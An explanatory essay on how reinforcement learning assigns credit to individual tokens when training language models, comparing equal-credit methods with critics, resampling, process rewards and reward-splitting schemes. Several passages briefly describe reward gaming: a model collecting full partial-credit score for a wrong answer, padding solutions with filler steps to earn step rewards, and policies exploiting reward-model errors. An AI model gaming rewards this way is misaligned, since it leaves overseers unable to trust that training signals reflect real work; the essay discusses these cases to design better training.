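Feng, in *Training LLMs using RL*, compares this kind of training to teaching a child mathematics by marking only her final answers. After a right answer, we adjust her brain to make everything she wrote more likely, and after a wrong one we do the opposite, so her best step and her most pointless one get the same treatment. REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO all work this way, multiplying the gradient of every token's log-probability by the same advantage within a response. In the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra", "The" gets as much credit as "Canberra".

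### Why equal credit is right on average

Suppose half of the model's responses begin "The capital of Australia is" and half begin "Australia's capital is", and the opening has no effect on which city follows. With a baseline of 0.3, a right answer has an advantage of 0.7 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.3. In 1,000 responses with exactly these proportions, the advantages add up as follows.

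| Choice | Right answers | Wrong answers | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins "The" | 150 | 350 | 105 − 105 = 0 |
| Begins "Australia's" | 150 | 350 | 105 − 105 = 0 |
| Names Canberra | 300 | 0 | +210 |
| Names Sydney | 0 | 700 | −210 |

Each opening gets undeserved credit in some responses and undeserved blame in others, and these cancel out. The credit for the city remains, because the choice of city determines the reward.

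The same holds for any policy. Let $s$ be the prompt and the text so far, and let $Q(s,v)$ be the average advantage of responses that continue with token $v$. Averaged over everything the policy might write from this point, the update for the next token is

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\,Q(s,v)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s)$$

If the choice of token doesn't affect the reward, $Q$ is the same for every $v$ and comes outside the sum. The rest of the expression is then zero, because the probabilities always sum to one:

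$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

If the choice does matter, the formula weights each candidate by its average advantage, even though the algorithm never calculates $Q$. With two candidates of probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the average push on the first one's logit (the raw score that the softmax turns into a probability) is $p(1-p)(Q_1 - Q_2)$. For Canberra against Sydney, that is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 1 = 0.21$.

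$Q$ also includes delayed effects. If the word "however" leads a model to recheck its work and correct a mistake 200 tokens later, responses containing "however" will have higher advantages on average, and the word will get the credit.

The result holds on average over responses from the current policy, and it takes the reward as given. If a reward model scores a confident tone too highly, equal credit will reinforce confident words as reliably as it reinforces "Canberra". In any single batch, the cancellation is also incomplete. If the only right answer among four begins with "The", the update also makes "The" more likely. Feng points out that the variance of such an estimate can be enormous.

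### How much noise the other tokens add

A pretrained policy reduces this noise because it has already made up its mind about many tokens. To see by how much, consider the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits at its position. It is 1 minus the token's probability for the sampled token, and minus the probability for every other token. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, give its squared length when the policy samples token $y$:

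$$1 - 2\pi(y) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$$

Averaging over the tokens that the policy might sample gives

$$1 - \sum_v \pi(v)^2$$

The sum of the squared token probabilities is the probability that two independent samples would be the same token. When the policy is certain of the next token, this sum is 1 and the token contributes no gradient. The size of the update therefore differs between tokens even though equal credit gives them all the same advantage.

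The updates also vary widely around this average. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the squared length is 0.0002 when the policy samples the likely token and 1.96 when it samples the unlikely one. Nearly all the noise at such a position comes from rarely sampling the unlikely token, which equal credit strongly reinforces whenever the response happens to succeed.

Now take a response of 100 tokens in which only one token matters, the choice between two cities, with a 30% chance of the right one. The advantage has an average square of $0.3 \times 0.7^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.21$. An irrelevant token's average gradient is zero, so its contribution to the variance is 0.21 times its average squared length. If the sum of squares is 0.98, as it is with probabilities of 99% and 1%, the 99 irrelevant tokens together add

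$$99 \times 0.21 \times (1 - 0.98) \approx 0.42$$

If the policy instead chose them uniformly from 32,000 tokens, they would add 20.8. The signal is the squared length of the average gradient at the decisive token, which is 0.088, and that token also adds 0.07 of noise. Averaging over $n$ independent responses divides the noise by $n$, so we can calculate how many responses are needed to reduce the noise to the level of the signal.

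| The 99 irrelevant tokens | Average sum of squares | Noise they add | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly deterministic | 0.98 | 0.42 | About 6 |
| Most likely token has 60% on average | 0.36 to 0.60 | 8 to 13 | 95 to 152 |
| Uniform over 32,000 | 0.00003 | 20.8 | About 240 |

The middle row uses the concentration that Ahmadian and colleagues measured in their fine-tuned Llama model. The sum of the squared probabilities lies between the square of the largest probability and the largest probability, which gives the range. By this measure, the chat model's noise is still about half that of uniform sampling. A fiftyfold reduction would require nearly every token to be close to certain.

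Mathematical reasoning is probably closer to that. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) shows that the average squared length is at most $1 - e^{-H}$, where $H is the entropy$. For the entropies that Wang and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B, this means the noise from 99 typical tokens is at most about 7, and it could be much lower.

The baseline matters as much as the policy's confidence. If a reward model gave 11 for Canberra and 10 for Sydney, and the algorithm subtracted no baseline, the average squared weight would be 106 instead of 0.21. Even the nearly deterministic tokens would then add about 210.

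Looking only at logits is a simplification, because each position has its own logits and noise at one position couldn't disturb the choice at another. In a real model it can, since all positions share the same weights, and an update that makes "The" more likely may also affect "Canberra". Li, Xu and colleagues use logit gradients in place of weight gradients. They justify this for the final layer, where the two are nearly proportional, but have to assume it for the rest of the network. Adding up the noise token by token is also an approximation. The exact formula in *COPC* (2026) includes a covariance for every pair of tokens, so contributions from different tokens can reinforce or offset one another.

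### PPO against REINFORCE on human preferences

Ahmadian and colleagues ran the main test of whether RLHF needs anything more refined than equal credit for every token. They started from supervised fine-tuned models and used rewards learned from human preferences. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to answer in a dialogue (Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, or HH), and trained Llama-7B on the dialogues only.

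Their first experiment varied $\lambda$, a setting in generalised advantage estimation. Higher values make PPO rely less on its critic but add noise. They tried 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 with Llama on the dialogues, and the reward rose with each increase in $\lambda$. The critic's errors apparently did more harm than the noise it removed.

PPO's clipping was active in fewer than 5% of cases on average, and training went slightly better without it. But these runs took only two gradient steps on each batch, so the policy had little time to move away from the version that generated the responses. Wang and colleagues took sixteen in their runs with verifiable rewards, where clipping would be active more often.

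The main comparison used GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summary to the reference summary, and the trained model's dialogue response to the one people had chosen in the dataset.

| Method | How it assigns credit | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | By token, with a critic and clipping | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | By token, final reward minus the critic's prediction | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
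| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | Equal | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two samples per prompt | Equal | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four samples per prompt | Equal | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The second and third rows give the cleanest test of equal credit. Vanilla policy gradient here means PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping, so it still uses a critic to set a separate baseline at each token. REINFORCE subtracts the average of past rewards from the reward of the whole response, which gives every token the same baseline. REINFORCE did at least as well as vanilla policy gradient in all three settings.

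The TL;DR evaluation used 1,000 test prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 3.1-point gap between PPO and REINFORCE could therefore be chance, but the 10.3-point gap between PPO and four-sample RLOO is too large for that. Still, RLOO's advantage over PPO doesn't come from equal credit alone, because RLOO also has a better baseline than REINFORCE, computed separately for each prompt.

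PPO's worst result probably reflects a problem with that particular run more than its way of assigning credit. With Llama on the dialogues, its responses shrank to an average of 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE and about 60 for RLOO. The five methods rank in the same order by response length and by win rate in this setting, so GPT-4 may have rated answers higher when they were long enough to be useful. The experiment that varied $\lambda$ also used this setting, so the clearest evidence against relying on the critic comes from a case where PPO was failing for reasons nobody identified.

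Tuning is another possible explanation, because PPO might have done better with a lower learning rate. Ahmadian and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ in all the final runs, and it was the lowest rate they tried. They tried three rates for RLOO and only two for PPO and vanilla policy gradient, but the smaller search doesn't explain the gap, because both searches included $10^{-6}$. The paper doesn't compare GPT-4's verdicts with people's or check whether the policies were exploiting errors in the reward model.

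These experiments support giving every token equal credit when responses are short, the reward is learned, and the starting model is fine-tuned. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this works because a strong starting model makes the gradients less noisy. That explanation is harder to confirm, because they didn't measure the noise or start any run from a weaker policy. By the calculation above, their Llama model was only moderately certain of its tokens. Short responses and a good baseline could account for as much of the success as pretraining does.

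### What practice has adopted since

Training on verifiable rewards has largely followed Ahmadian and colleagues' recommendation. Li, Xu and colleagues write that baselines calculated from a group of responses are widely adopted, and Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, write that current recipes typically treat all tokens equally. The popularity of GRPO explains much of this, since it has no critic.

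Preference training has changed less, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *S2T-RLHF* that PPO is still the most common choice for it. They attribute much of RLHF's instability to the single score, which doesn't show which part of a response earned the preference. But they warn against dividing the credit too finely. People judge claims, refusals and tone, which take at least a sentence to express, so a noisy preference contains little reliable information about single tokens. Splitting the score among tokens can then amplify the reward model's errors. Giving every token equal credit at least avoids guessing which tokens mattered.

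An experiment by Ahmadian and colleagues shows how noisy rewards affect training with equal credit. They added random noise to the reward model's output and compared RLOO with RAFT, which fine-tunes only on the highest-scoring of several samples. With large amounts of noise, RAFT's reward fell much further than RLOO's. A single misjudged score can change which sample RAFT trains on, whereas RLOO uses every sample and partly averages out the errors.

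### Training only on the uncertain tokens

If a few tokens decide the outcome, it might help to train only on those. Wang and colleagues tried this with high-entropy tokens, which they call "forking tokens". They trained the three Qwen3 base models using DAPO with verifiable rewards. Their standard runs updated on every token, while the comparison runs updated only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The selected tokens in each response still shared one advantage.

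| Base model | 2024 AIME, all tokens → top 20% | 2025 AIME, all tokens → top 20% | Average of six tests, all tokens → top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% → 63.5% | 45.6% → 56.7% | 66.6% → 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% → 50.4% | 38.1% → 42.9% | 61.4% → 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% → 34.6% | 25.4% → 26.3% | 53.7% → 54.2% |

Training on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, training on the top 10% did slightly worse than training on the top 20%, and training on all the tokens did clearly worse. Training on the top 20% also gave better results on a programming test, although the training problems were mostly mathematical.

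The formula for the average update explains why so many tokens are dispensable. A choice contributes $p(1-p)(Q_1 - Q_2)$, so it matters only if the alternatives have some probability and lead to different rewards. When a token is 99.9% certain, its alternatives have almost no probability, so discarding it loses little signal. But it also removes little noise, so noise reduction doesn't obviously explain the large gains at 32 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the top 20% of tokens helps by preserving exploration, since these runs kept a higher overall entropy. These runs also produced longer responses. On the 2024 AIME, the 32-billion-parameter model's average rose from about 9,600 tokens to 12,200, and the extra reasoning may have produced some of the gain.

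Later work supports the idea that uncertain tokens have a large influence. In *EP-GRPO*, randomly replacing the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in a trained model's solutions reduced accuracy over 3.5 times as much as replacing the 5% with the lowest. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) finds that the largest updates fall mainly on high-entropy tokens. In *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), about a quarter of tokens have high entropy, and the remaining tokens have almost the same entropy distribution in successful and failed responses.

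A token can affect the answer without being useful for training, though. Dong and colleagues traced which tokens pass information from the question to the answer, then blocked attention to 20% of the tokens in Qwen3-4B-Base's solutions to grade-school problems. Blocking the tokens that carried the most information changed 45.9% of the answers, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for those that carried the least. The most important tokens were often punctuation marks, line breaks, variable names and operators, rather than words like "however". A digit copied from the question can be essential to the answer, but training on it teaches the policy nothing if the policy already copies it correctly every time.

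The claim that high-entropy tokens are the best ones to train on has less support. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on Qwen3-8B-Base with verifiable rewards and added a control that updated on a random 20% of tokens.

| Tokens used | AIME | MATH | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8% | 71.8% | 34.4% |
| Random 20% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 33.7% |
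| 20% with the highest entropy | 1.8% | 74.4% | 34.4% |

Choosing the most uncertain tokens did no better on average than using every token, and less than a point better than choosing tokens at random. It did worst on AIME, the test on which Wang and colleagues saw their largest gains. The two papers don't strictly contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues also found almost no gain at this model size. The training differed too, since Li, Wu and colleagues averaged the loss over only the selected tokens, which gives each more weight, whereas Wang and colleagues divided by the total number of tokens. The large gains at 14 and 32 billion parameters need a similar test against randomly chosen tokens.

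A random subset of tokens works because it estimates the same gradient as the full set. *Not all tokens are needed (NAT)* (2026) proves this for GRPO, if the algorithm reweights the remaining tokens to make up for the missing ones. With 20% of the tokens, each counts five times as much. The average update stays the same, but individual updates are noisier, with gradients typically about 2.2 times as long. The method saves some of the computation for updating the model but little of the rest, since the model still has to process the whole text.

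Selecting tokens by entropy changes the average update and can also add noise. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) points out that the policy often chooses low-probability tokens at high-entropy positions. These tokens produce large gradients, so emphasising them too heavily can make training unstable. Other ways of choosing tokens can be worse. Li, Wu and colleagues also trained on the 20% of tokens whose attention was spread most widely over the earlier text, a property only weakly related to entropy, and five of eight runs collapsed.

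### What longer responses change

A confident policy reduces the noise each token adds, but the total can still be large in a long response. The example with 100 tokens had one decisive choice and 99 irrelevant tokens. If the response grows to 10,000 tokens and still has only one decisive choice, the nearly deterministic tokens add 42 units of noise, twice as much as the uniform ones did at 100 tokens. The number of responses needed rises from about 6 to about 480.

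This is a pessimistic way to lengthen a response, because a long solution usually contains more than one decision that matters, and some of those decisions recur. For example, the policy may decide twenty times in one response whether to check a result, and again on other problems. If checking tends to help, the policy can learn this from all of those decisions because they share the same weights.

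Measurements support the general trend, but it has exceptions. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, sampled 128 responses to one mathematics problem from Qwen2.5-7B and found that the variance of a response's gradient grew roughly in proportion to its length. Li, Xu and colleagues, using their logit-based estimate of gradient size, found that responses of the same length differed widely and that, within a group of responses to one prompt, the longer ones had smaller total gradients. A long response made up mostly of routine algebra may contain fewer uncertain tokens than a short, hesitant one.

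GRPO and DAPO divide by length to offset its effect, GRPO within each response and DAPO across the batch. Under GRPO, tokens in responses of different lengths therefore no longer get equal credit. If a 100-token wrong answer and a 1,000-token wrong answer have the same advantage, each token of the longer one receives a tenth of the penalty. He et al. show that such divisions bias the gradient, and that updates shrink as responses get longer during training. They propose weights that depend on length but always add up to the same total, and describe the result as unbiased. It is exactly unbiased only if long and short responses have the same gradient on average, which is doubtful when length is related to correctness. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) keeps length inside the average for a similar reason, and concludes that longer responses alone don't determine how the noise changes.

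Equal credit can work even for very long responses. Wang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, trained on all the tokens in its responses, wrote about 160 times as much per response as Ahmadian and colleagues' RLOO models and solved more than half of the 2024 AIME problems. Other runs have broken down. When Li, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on verifiable rewards, with standard group baselines and responses of up to 8,192 tokens, the model improved for hundreds of steps before the gradients suddenly grew and its scores fell.

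Replacing the group average with a baseline that changes from token to token and gives more weight to responses that have already accumulated large gradients kept training stable. The best score on the 2025 AIME with this baseline was 30.3%, compared with 25.3% for GRPO and 24.4% for RLOO. Groups of four responses also did about as well as groups of 32, which suggests that much of the computation spent on large groups goes into averaging out noise that a better baseline could remove.

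## Giving different tokens different credit

### A mistake inside a correct answer

Giving every token in a response equal credit produces the right update on average, but when responses are thousands of tokens long, it can take many of them to get close to that average. Until then, training reinforces mistakes in successful responses and discourages good steps in failed ones.

Suppose a shop takes 20% off a £50 coat and then adds 10% tax. A language model is asked for the final price, and an automatic check gives it a reward of 1 for the right answer, £44. The table shows one successful response, with invented probabilities that the model would reach the right answer if it continued from each point.

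| Step | Chance of success, before → after | Change | Equal credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Multiply by 0.8, then by 1.1." | 0.4 → 0.8 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| "50 × 0.8 = 45." | 0.8 → 0.1 | −0.7 | +0.6 |
| "Check: 20% of 50 is 10, so that should be 40." | 0.1 → 0.9 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| "40 × 1.1 = 44." | 0.9 → 1 | +0.1 | +0.6 |

With a baseline of 0.4, equal credit gives every token an advantage of 0.6, including those in the arithmetic slip. The changes in the third column also add up to 0.6, but they give the slip negative credit. If the model had skipped the check and answered £49.50, equal credit would have given every token an advantage of −0.4, including those in the correct first step.

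*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this a failure of credit assignment. It makes learning less efficient, but equal credit will still discourage the slip eventually, because responses containing it usually fail. The delay matters more as responses get longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, reports that DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the 2025 AIME. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, where a turn is one response from the model followed by a result from a tool or environment. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one, but says elsewhere that no such universal multiplier exists. The second statement fits better with the earlier calculations, in which the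 noise depended on how uncertain each token was.

Methods for finer credit try to estimate the third column of the table, and differ mainly in where they get the probabilities.

### Learned critics

PPO gets them from its critic. Developers usually start the critic as a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model or the reward model, and replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. Training then minimises the squared error between this number and the final reward $R$, averaged over the positions in a response:

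$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V_\phi(s_t) - R\big)^2\right]$$

The critic therefore starts with what the pretrained model learned about text, but it has to learn from the rewards which partial responses are likely to succeed. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reports that the critic and its optimiser need 112 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model. Training the critic also adds a forward and a backward pass to each update.

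Kazemnejad and colleagues tested critics on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. To get a nearly exact value for each reasoning step, they had DeepSeekMath 7B continue from that point 256 times and counted the successes. The critic's predictions came within 0.05 of this value at most 65% of the time. When they sampled five next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one barely more often than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. They suspect that the critic memorises the openings of solutions, which resemble its training data, and generalises poorly to the more varied text that follows.

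These critics looked well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70–90% of the variance in the reward. A critic can explain most of the variance by recognising which problems are easy, but credit assignment requires it to distinguish between two continuations of the same problem. Some of the five steps may have been almost equally good, which would make them hard to rank. Near-ties can't be the whole explanation, though, because averages over sampled continuations identified the best step much more reliably.

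Another problem appears when responses are long. A critic that starts as a copy of a reward model misjudges unfinished responses, because the reward model learned to score finished ones. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) finds that this error gives earlier tokens higher advantages, so the model learns to write shorter and shorter responses. The paper proposes freezing the policy, training the critic on the final rewards of responses sampled from it until the critic's predictions are accurate, and only then starting reinforcement learning.

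*VAPO* (2025) adopts this repair and also separates the $\lambda$ used to train the critic from the one used to train the policy. With a single $\lambda$ of 0.95, almost none of a final reward would reach a token thousands of positions earlier. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), Shan, Zhong and colleagues propose a different repair, a critic that writes out its reasoning before it gives a value. They argue that a single forward pass limits how well a critic can judge a partial solution. They report better rankings, and policies that perform better after training than those trained with ordinary critics or with none. These gains have to be weighed against the extra compute needed to generate text for every estimate.

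### Sampling again from the middle

The 256 continuations that Kazemnejad and colleagues used to test critics also suggest a way to do without one. Their method, VinePPO, returns to the start of each reasoning step, samples $K$ continuations from the current policy, and averages their rewards:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

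Here $\eta_k$ is the $k$-th continuation. Every token in a step gets the same advantage $\hat A_t$, and PPO uses these advantages in place of the critic's. The continuations serve only to estimate values, and the policy doesn't train on them.

These estimates are noisy. With VinePPO's default of nine continuations and a 50% chance of success, the standard error is 0.17, so a single estimate isn't precise enough to detect a step that changes that chance by 0.1. But the estimates are unbiased, so their errors tend to cancel over many responses, whereas a critic may have the same error every time.

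The method relies on two properties of language models. One is that a partial response is just text, so feeding it back to the model restores the situation exactly, whereas standard game environments for reinforcement learning can restart only from the beginning. Zhang notes that rerunning the text may slightly change the model's internal calculations, and recommends measuring how much this affects the estimates. The other property is that a pretrained policy can write a sensible continuation from almost any point. A random policy's continuations would nearly all fail, so the estimated value of every step would be equally low.

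Generating the continuations takes a lot of compute. For a solution with ten equal steps, generating nine continuations from the start of each step produces about as much text as 50 complete solutions. Each training iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for RhoMath, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Even so, on the same hardware, VinePPO passed PPO's best accuracy in less time than PPO took to reach it.

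| Model | Fewer training steps than PPO | Less time than PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |

VinePPO also reached higher test accuracy than RLOO and GRPO, which give every token in a response equal credit, and its lead was larger on competition problems than on grade-school ones. All the methods trained on 64 responses per question, but VinePPO generated many more to estimate values. A fairer test would let the equal-credit methods use as much computation as VinePPO by sampling more responses per question.

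Kazemnejad and colleagues give a reason why precise credit might be more worthwhile for language models than for other agents. An agent that starts with random behaviour has a lot to learn quickly, so it does better to collect more experience than to perfect each update. When the policy is already capable, they argue, it makes sense to use more computation to get each update right.

### Rewarding steps

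A process reward model scores the individual steps of a solution. Developers train it in advance, so they don't have to sample new continuations at every update. The usual historical reference is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) by Lightman and colleagues, who had people label the steps. Human labels are expensive, and later work mostly replaced them. As Zhang describes it, Math-Shepherd samples several continuations after each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. A process reward model trained this way stores the kind of estimate that VinePPO calculates from new samples. Its labels also depend on the ability of the model that wrote the continuations, because a sound but difficult step will be labeled incorrect if that model can't finish the solution. *GeneralThinker* (2026) points out that even automated process rewards need extra search or training.

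How to use the scores is a separate choice. If each step earns its probability of success, the model can profit from padding. After the check in the coat example, it could write "Let me continue carefully" ten times and earn 0.9 each time. Rewarding the change in probability removes that incentive:

$$r_s = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,s) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,s-1)$$

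*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2025) builds a method on this idea, using sampled continuations to estimate how much each step raises the probability of success. A step that leaves that probability at 0.9 earns no reward. Over a whole response, the rewards add up to the final value minus the initial one, however many steps there are. This protects against padding only if the final value is the actual result. If it is the reward model's estimate, the policy can still earn reward by writing a wrong solution that the reward model scores highly.

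In the experiments on partial credit for an AIME problem, one model learned to collect the maximum score for a wrong answer, which showed how a dense reward can mislead training. Zhang describes a similar weakness in methods that add up step scores, where a model can raise the total by writing safe steps that don't contribute to the answer. PURE, a method from 2025, instead uses the lowest score among the remaining steps. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, adding three more safe steps at 0.9 would raise the sum from 2.9 to 5.6 but leave the minimum at 0.2.

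Process rewards can produce large gains, but it is harder to say how much of the gain comes from finer credit. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, present a method called P2T that divides each step's score among its tokens. It estimates how much the score would change if a padding token replaced token $i$:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing), \qquad r_i = R_s\left(1 + \eta\,\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}\right)$$

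Here $e_i$ and $e_\varnothing$ are the reward model's vectors for the token and the padding token, $R_s$ is the step's score, and $\eta$ is 0.5. One forward and one backward pass give the influence $I_i$ of every token. The method then adds $r_i$ to GRPO's usual advantage. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised average accuracy on seven mathematics tests from 48.0% to 53.8%.

The comparison with GRPO changes both the reward and how it is divided among tokens, because plain GRPO used only the check on the final answer, without a process reward model. The formula suggests that the reward model's step scores account for most of the difference in results. In a step of 50 equally influential tokens, each token receives 1.01 times the step's score, and even a token with all the influence would receive only 1.5 times the score. Wu and colleagues also tried giving a smaller reward to tokens that lowered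 a step's score than to those that raised it, but this worked less well than ignoring whether a token raised or lowered the score.

### Dividing one score among tokens

For human preferences there is usually no way to check a step, but the reward model's score for the whole response can be divided among its tokens. The cheapest method uses the reward model's attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that determine how much it draws on each token. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Chan and colleagues give token $t$ a share in proportion to its weight $a_t$ in the reward model's last layer:

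$$r_t = a_t\, r(x,y), \qquad \sum_t a_t = 1$$

The reward model already calculates these attention weights, so using them adds little computation. But *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that attention isn't a reliable measure of a token's contribution and that the last layer's attention misses processing in earlier layers. Attention weights are also never negative, so if a response with a positive score contains one rude sentence, that sentence still gets positive credit.

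SCAR uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the $N$ tokens, phrases or sentences of a response, and $v(S)$ is the reward model's score when only the parts in $S$ are present. Each part's credit is the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the parts could be put together:

$$\text{SV}_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

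Suppose a response has a helpful sentence followed by a rude one. The helpful sentence alone scores 0.6, the rude one alone scores −0.4, both together score 0.4, and an empty response scores 0. Adding the helpful sentence raises the score by 0.6 if it is added first and by 0.8 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.7. Adding the rude one lowers the score by 0.4 or 0.2, so its Shapley value is −0.3. The two values add up to the full response's score of 0.4.

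An exact calculation requires scoring every subset of the parts, or about a million subsets for 20 sentences. SCAR reduces the number by grouping the parts and treating distant groups as single blocks. SCAR leaves blanks where parts are missing, so the reward model has to score texts of a kind that was probably not in its training data.

Cao and colleagues prove that this division leaves the best policy unchanged, because every complete response still earns the same total, but this doesn't guarantee that each token gets the right credit during training. For example, the helpful sentence is already there when the model writes the rude one, so the rude one changes the score by −0.2 instead of −0.3. On tasks that included summarisation and following instructions, Cao and colleagues report faster convergence and higher final rewards than with a single reward at the end or with attention weights.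 Both results measure how well the policy satisfies the reward model, and the method saves compute only if the reduction in training steps outweighs the additional scoring.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) produces token rewards as a by-product. Rafailov and colleagues showed in *From r to Q\** (2024) that a policy trained directly on comparisons in this way implicitly contains a reward for each token. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, write it as

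$$r_{\text{token}}(y_t) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt with the response so far, and $\pi^*$ is again the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. This is the same kind of quantity as the third column of the coat table. Let $V^*(s_t)$ be the reward, minus KL costs, that the optimal policy expects from a partial response. The token's reward then equals $V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$, the change in that expectation.

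A token's credit depends on how its probability under the optimal policy compares with its probability under the starting model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a token that the optimal policy makes twice as likely gets a credit of 0.07. A token that already has a probability of 99% under the starting model can get at most 0.001, because its probability can barely rise. Routine text that the starting model already predicts with near certainty therefore gets almost no positive credit.

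The formula is exact only for the optimal policy, and a real DPO model learns from a limited number of comparisons that don't rate individual tokens. Computing the rewards takes one pass through the DPO model and one through the reference model. *ARCA* (2026) describes RTO, which feeds these rewards to PPO. For verifiable rewards, *GRAIL* (2026) describes PRIME, which learns implicit process rewards during training using only whether final answers are right.

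T-REG adds token-level guidance to DPO by comparing each token's probability under two prompts, one asking the model for a better version of the response and one asking for a worse version. This relies on what the model already knows about good writing. Zhou and colleagues report win rates up to 3.8 and 4.4 percentage points higher than DPO's on two tests of following instructions. These gains don't show how T-REG compares with reinforcement learning that gives every token equal credit.

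The most useful comparison for preference rewards comes from Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*. Their method, DATC, first calculates how a small change in the policy's token probabilities would affect the reward model's score. It then gives more weight to tokens where GRPO's update would push in a direction that raises the score:

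$$\tilde A_t = A \cdot T\,\text{softmax}_t(A\,d_t/\tau)$$

$A$ is the response's usual advantage, and $T$ is its number of tokens. $d_t$ measures how well increasing the sampled token's probability aligns with raising the score, and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. In the main experiments, no token received more than four times the average weight. DATC used the same number of sampled responses as GRPO and only 5.7–9.1% more GPU time, so extra computation is unlikely to explain its gains.

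The table shows win rates against reference answers on two tests of general instruction following, for the Qwen3-14B base model after light supervised fine-tuning. RED is an earlier method that credits each token with the change in the reward model's score when the token is added.

| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, equal credit | 37.4% | 28.5% |
| RED | 13.2% | 22.3% |
| P2T | 36.4% | 29.7% |
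| DATC | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| DATC, weights shuffled among tokens | 32.6% | 27.0% |
| DATC without the direction of the update | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Giving tokens unequal credit doesn't by itself improve training. Assigning DATC's weights to the wrong tokens gave worse results than equal credit, and leaving out the direction of the update made the policy worse than it was before training. P2T did about as well as GRPO when both used the same reward model, which suggests that P2T's gains in mathematics came mostly from the added process reward model.

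RED may have done poorly for the same reason the critics were biased, since it also uses a reward model to score unfinished responses. But Hu and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and Zhang reports that RED improved PPO in its original tests. DATC's advantage on AlpacaEval was 12.2 points for this model but only 0.9 for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, which is less than the variation between runs. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the advantage was larger with the instruction-tuned model (5.5 points) than with the base model (2.9). The results therefore don't show that a stronger starting model makes finer credit less useful.

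### Several rewards at once

Giving every token equal credit is especially crude when a response earns several rewards, because each reward may depend on a different part of the text. For example, a database query can follow the required format and run without errors but return the wrong rows because it uses "at least 30" instead of "more than 30". Crediting every token with the sum of the rewards may then reinforce the faulty comparison.

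Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, use the policy itself to find the relevant tokens. Their method, MRTPO, runs the finished response through the policy with all the information that the checkers use, such as the required format and the correct query. It then removes one checker's information at a time and measures how much the probabilities at each position change. If $q_{k,t}$ is the change at token $t$ for reward $k$, and $\bar q_k$ is its average over the response, the token's weight for that reward is

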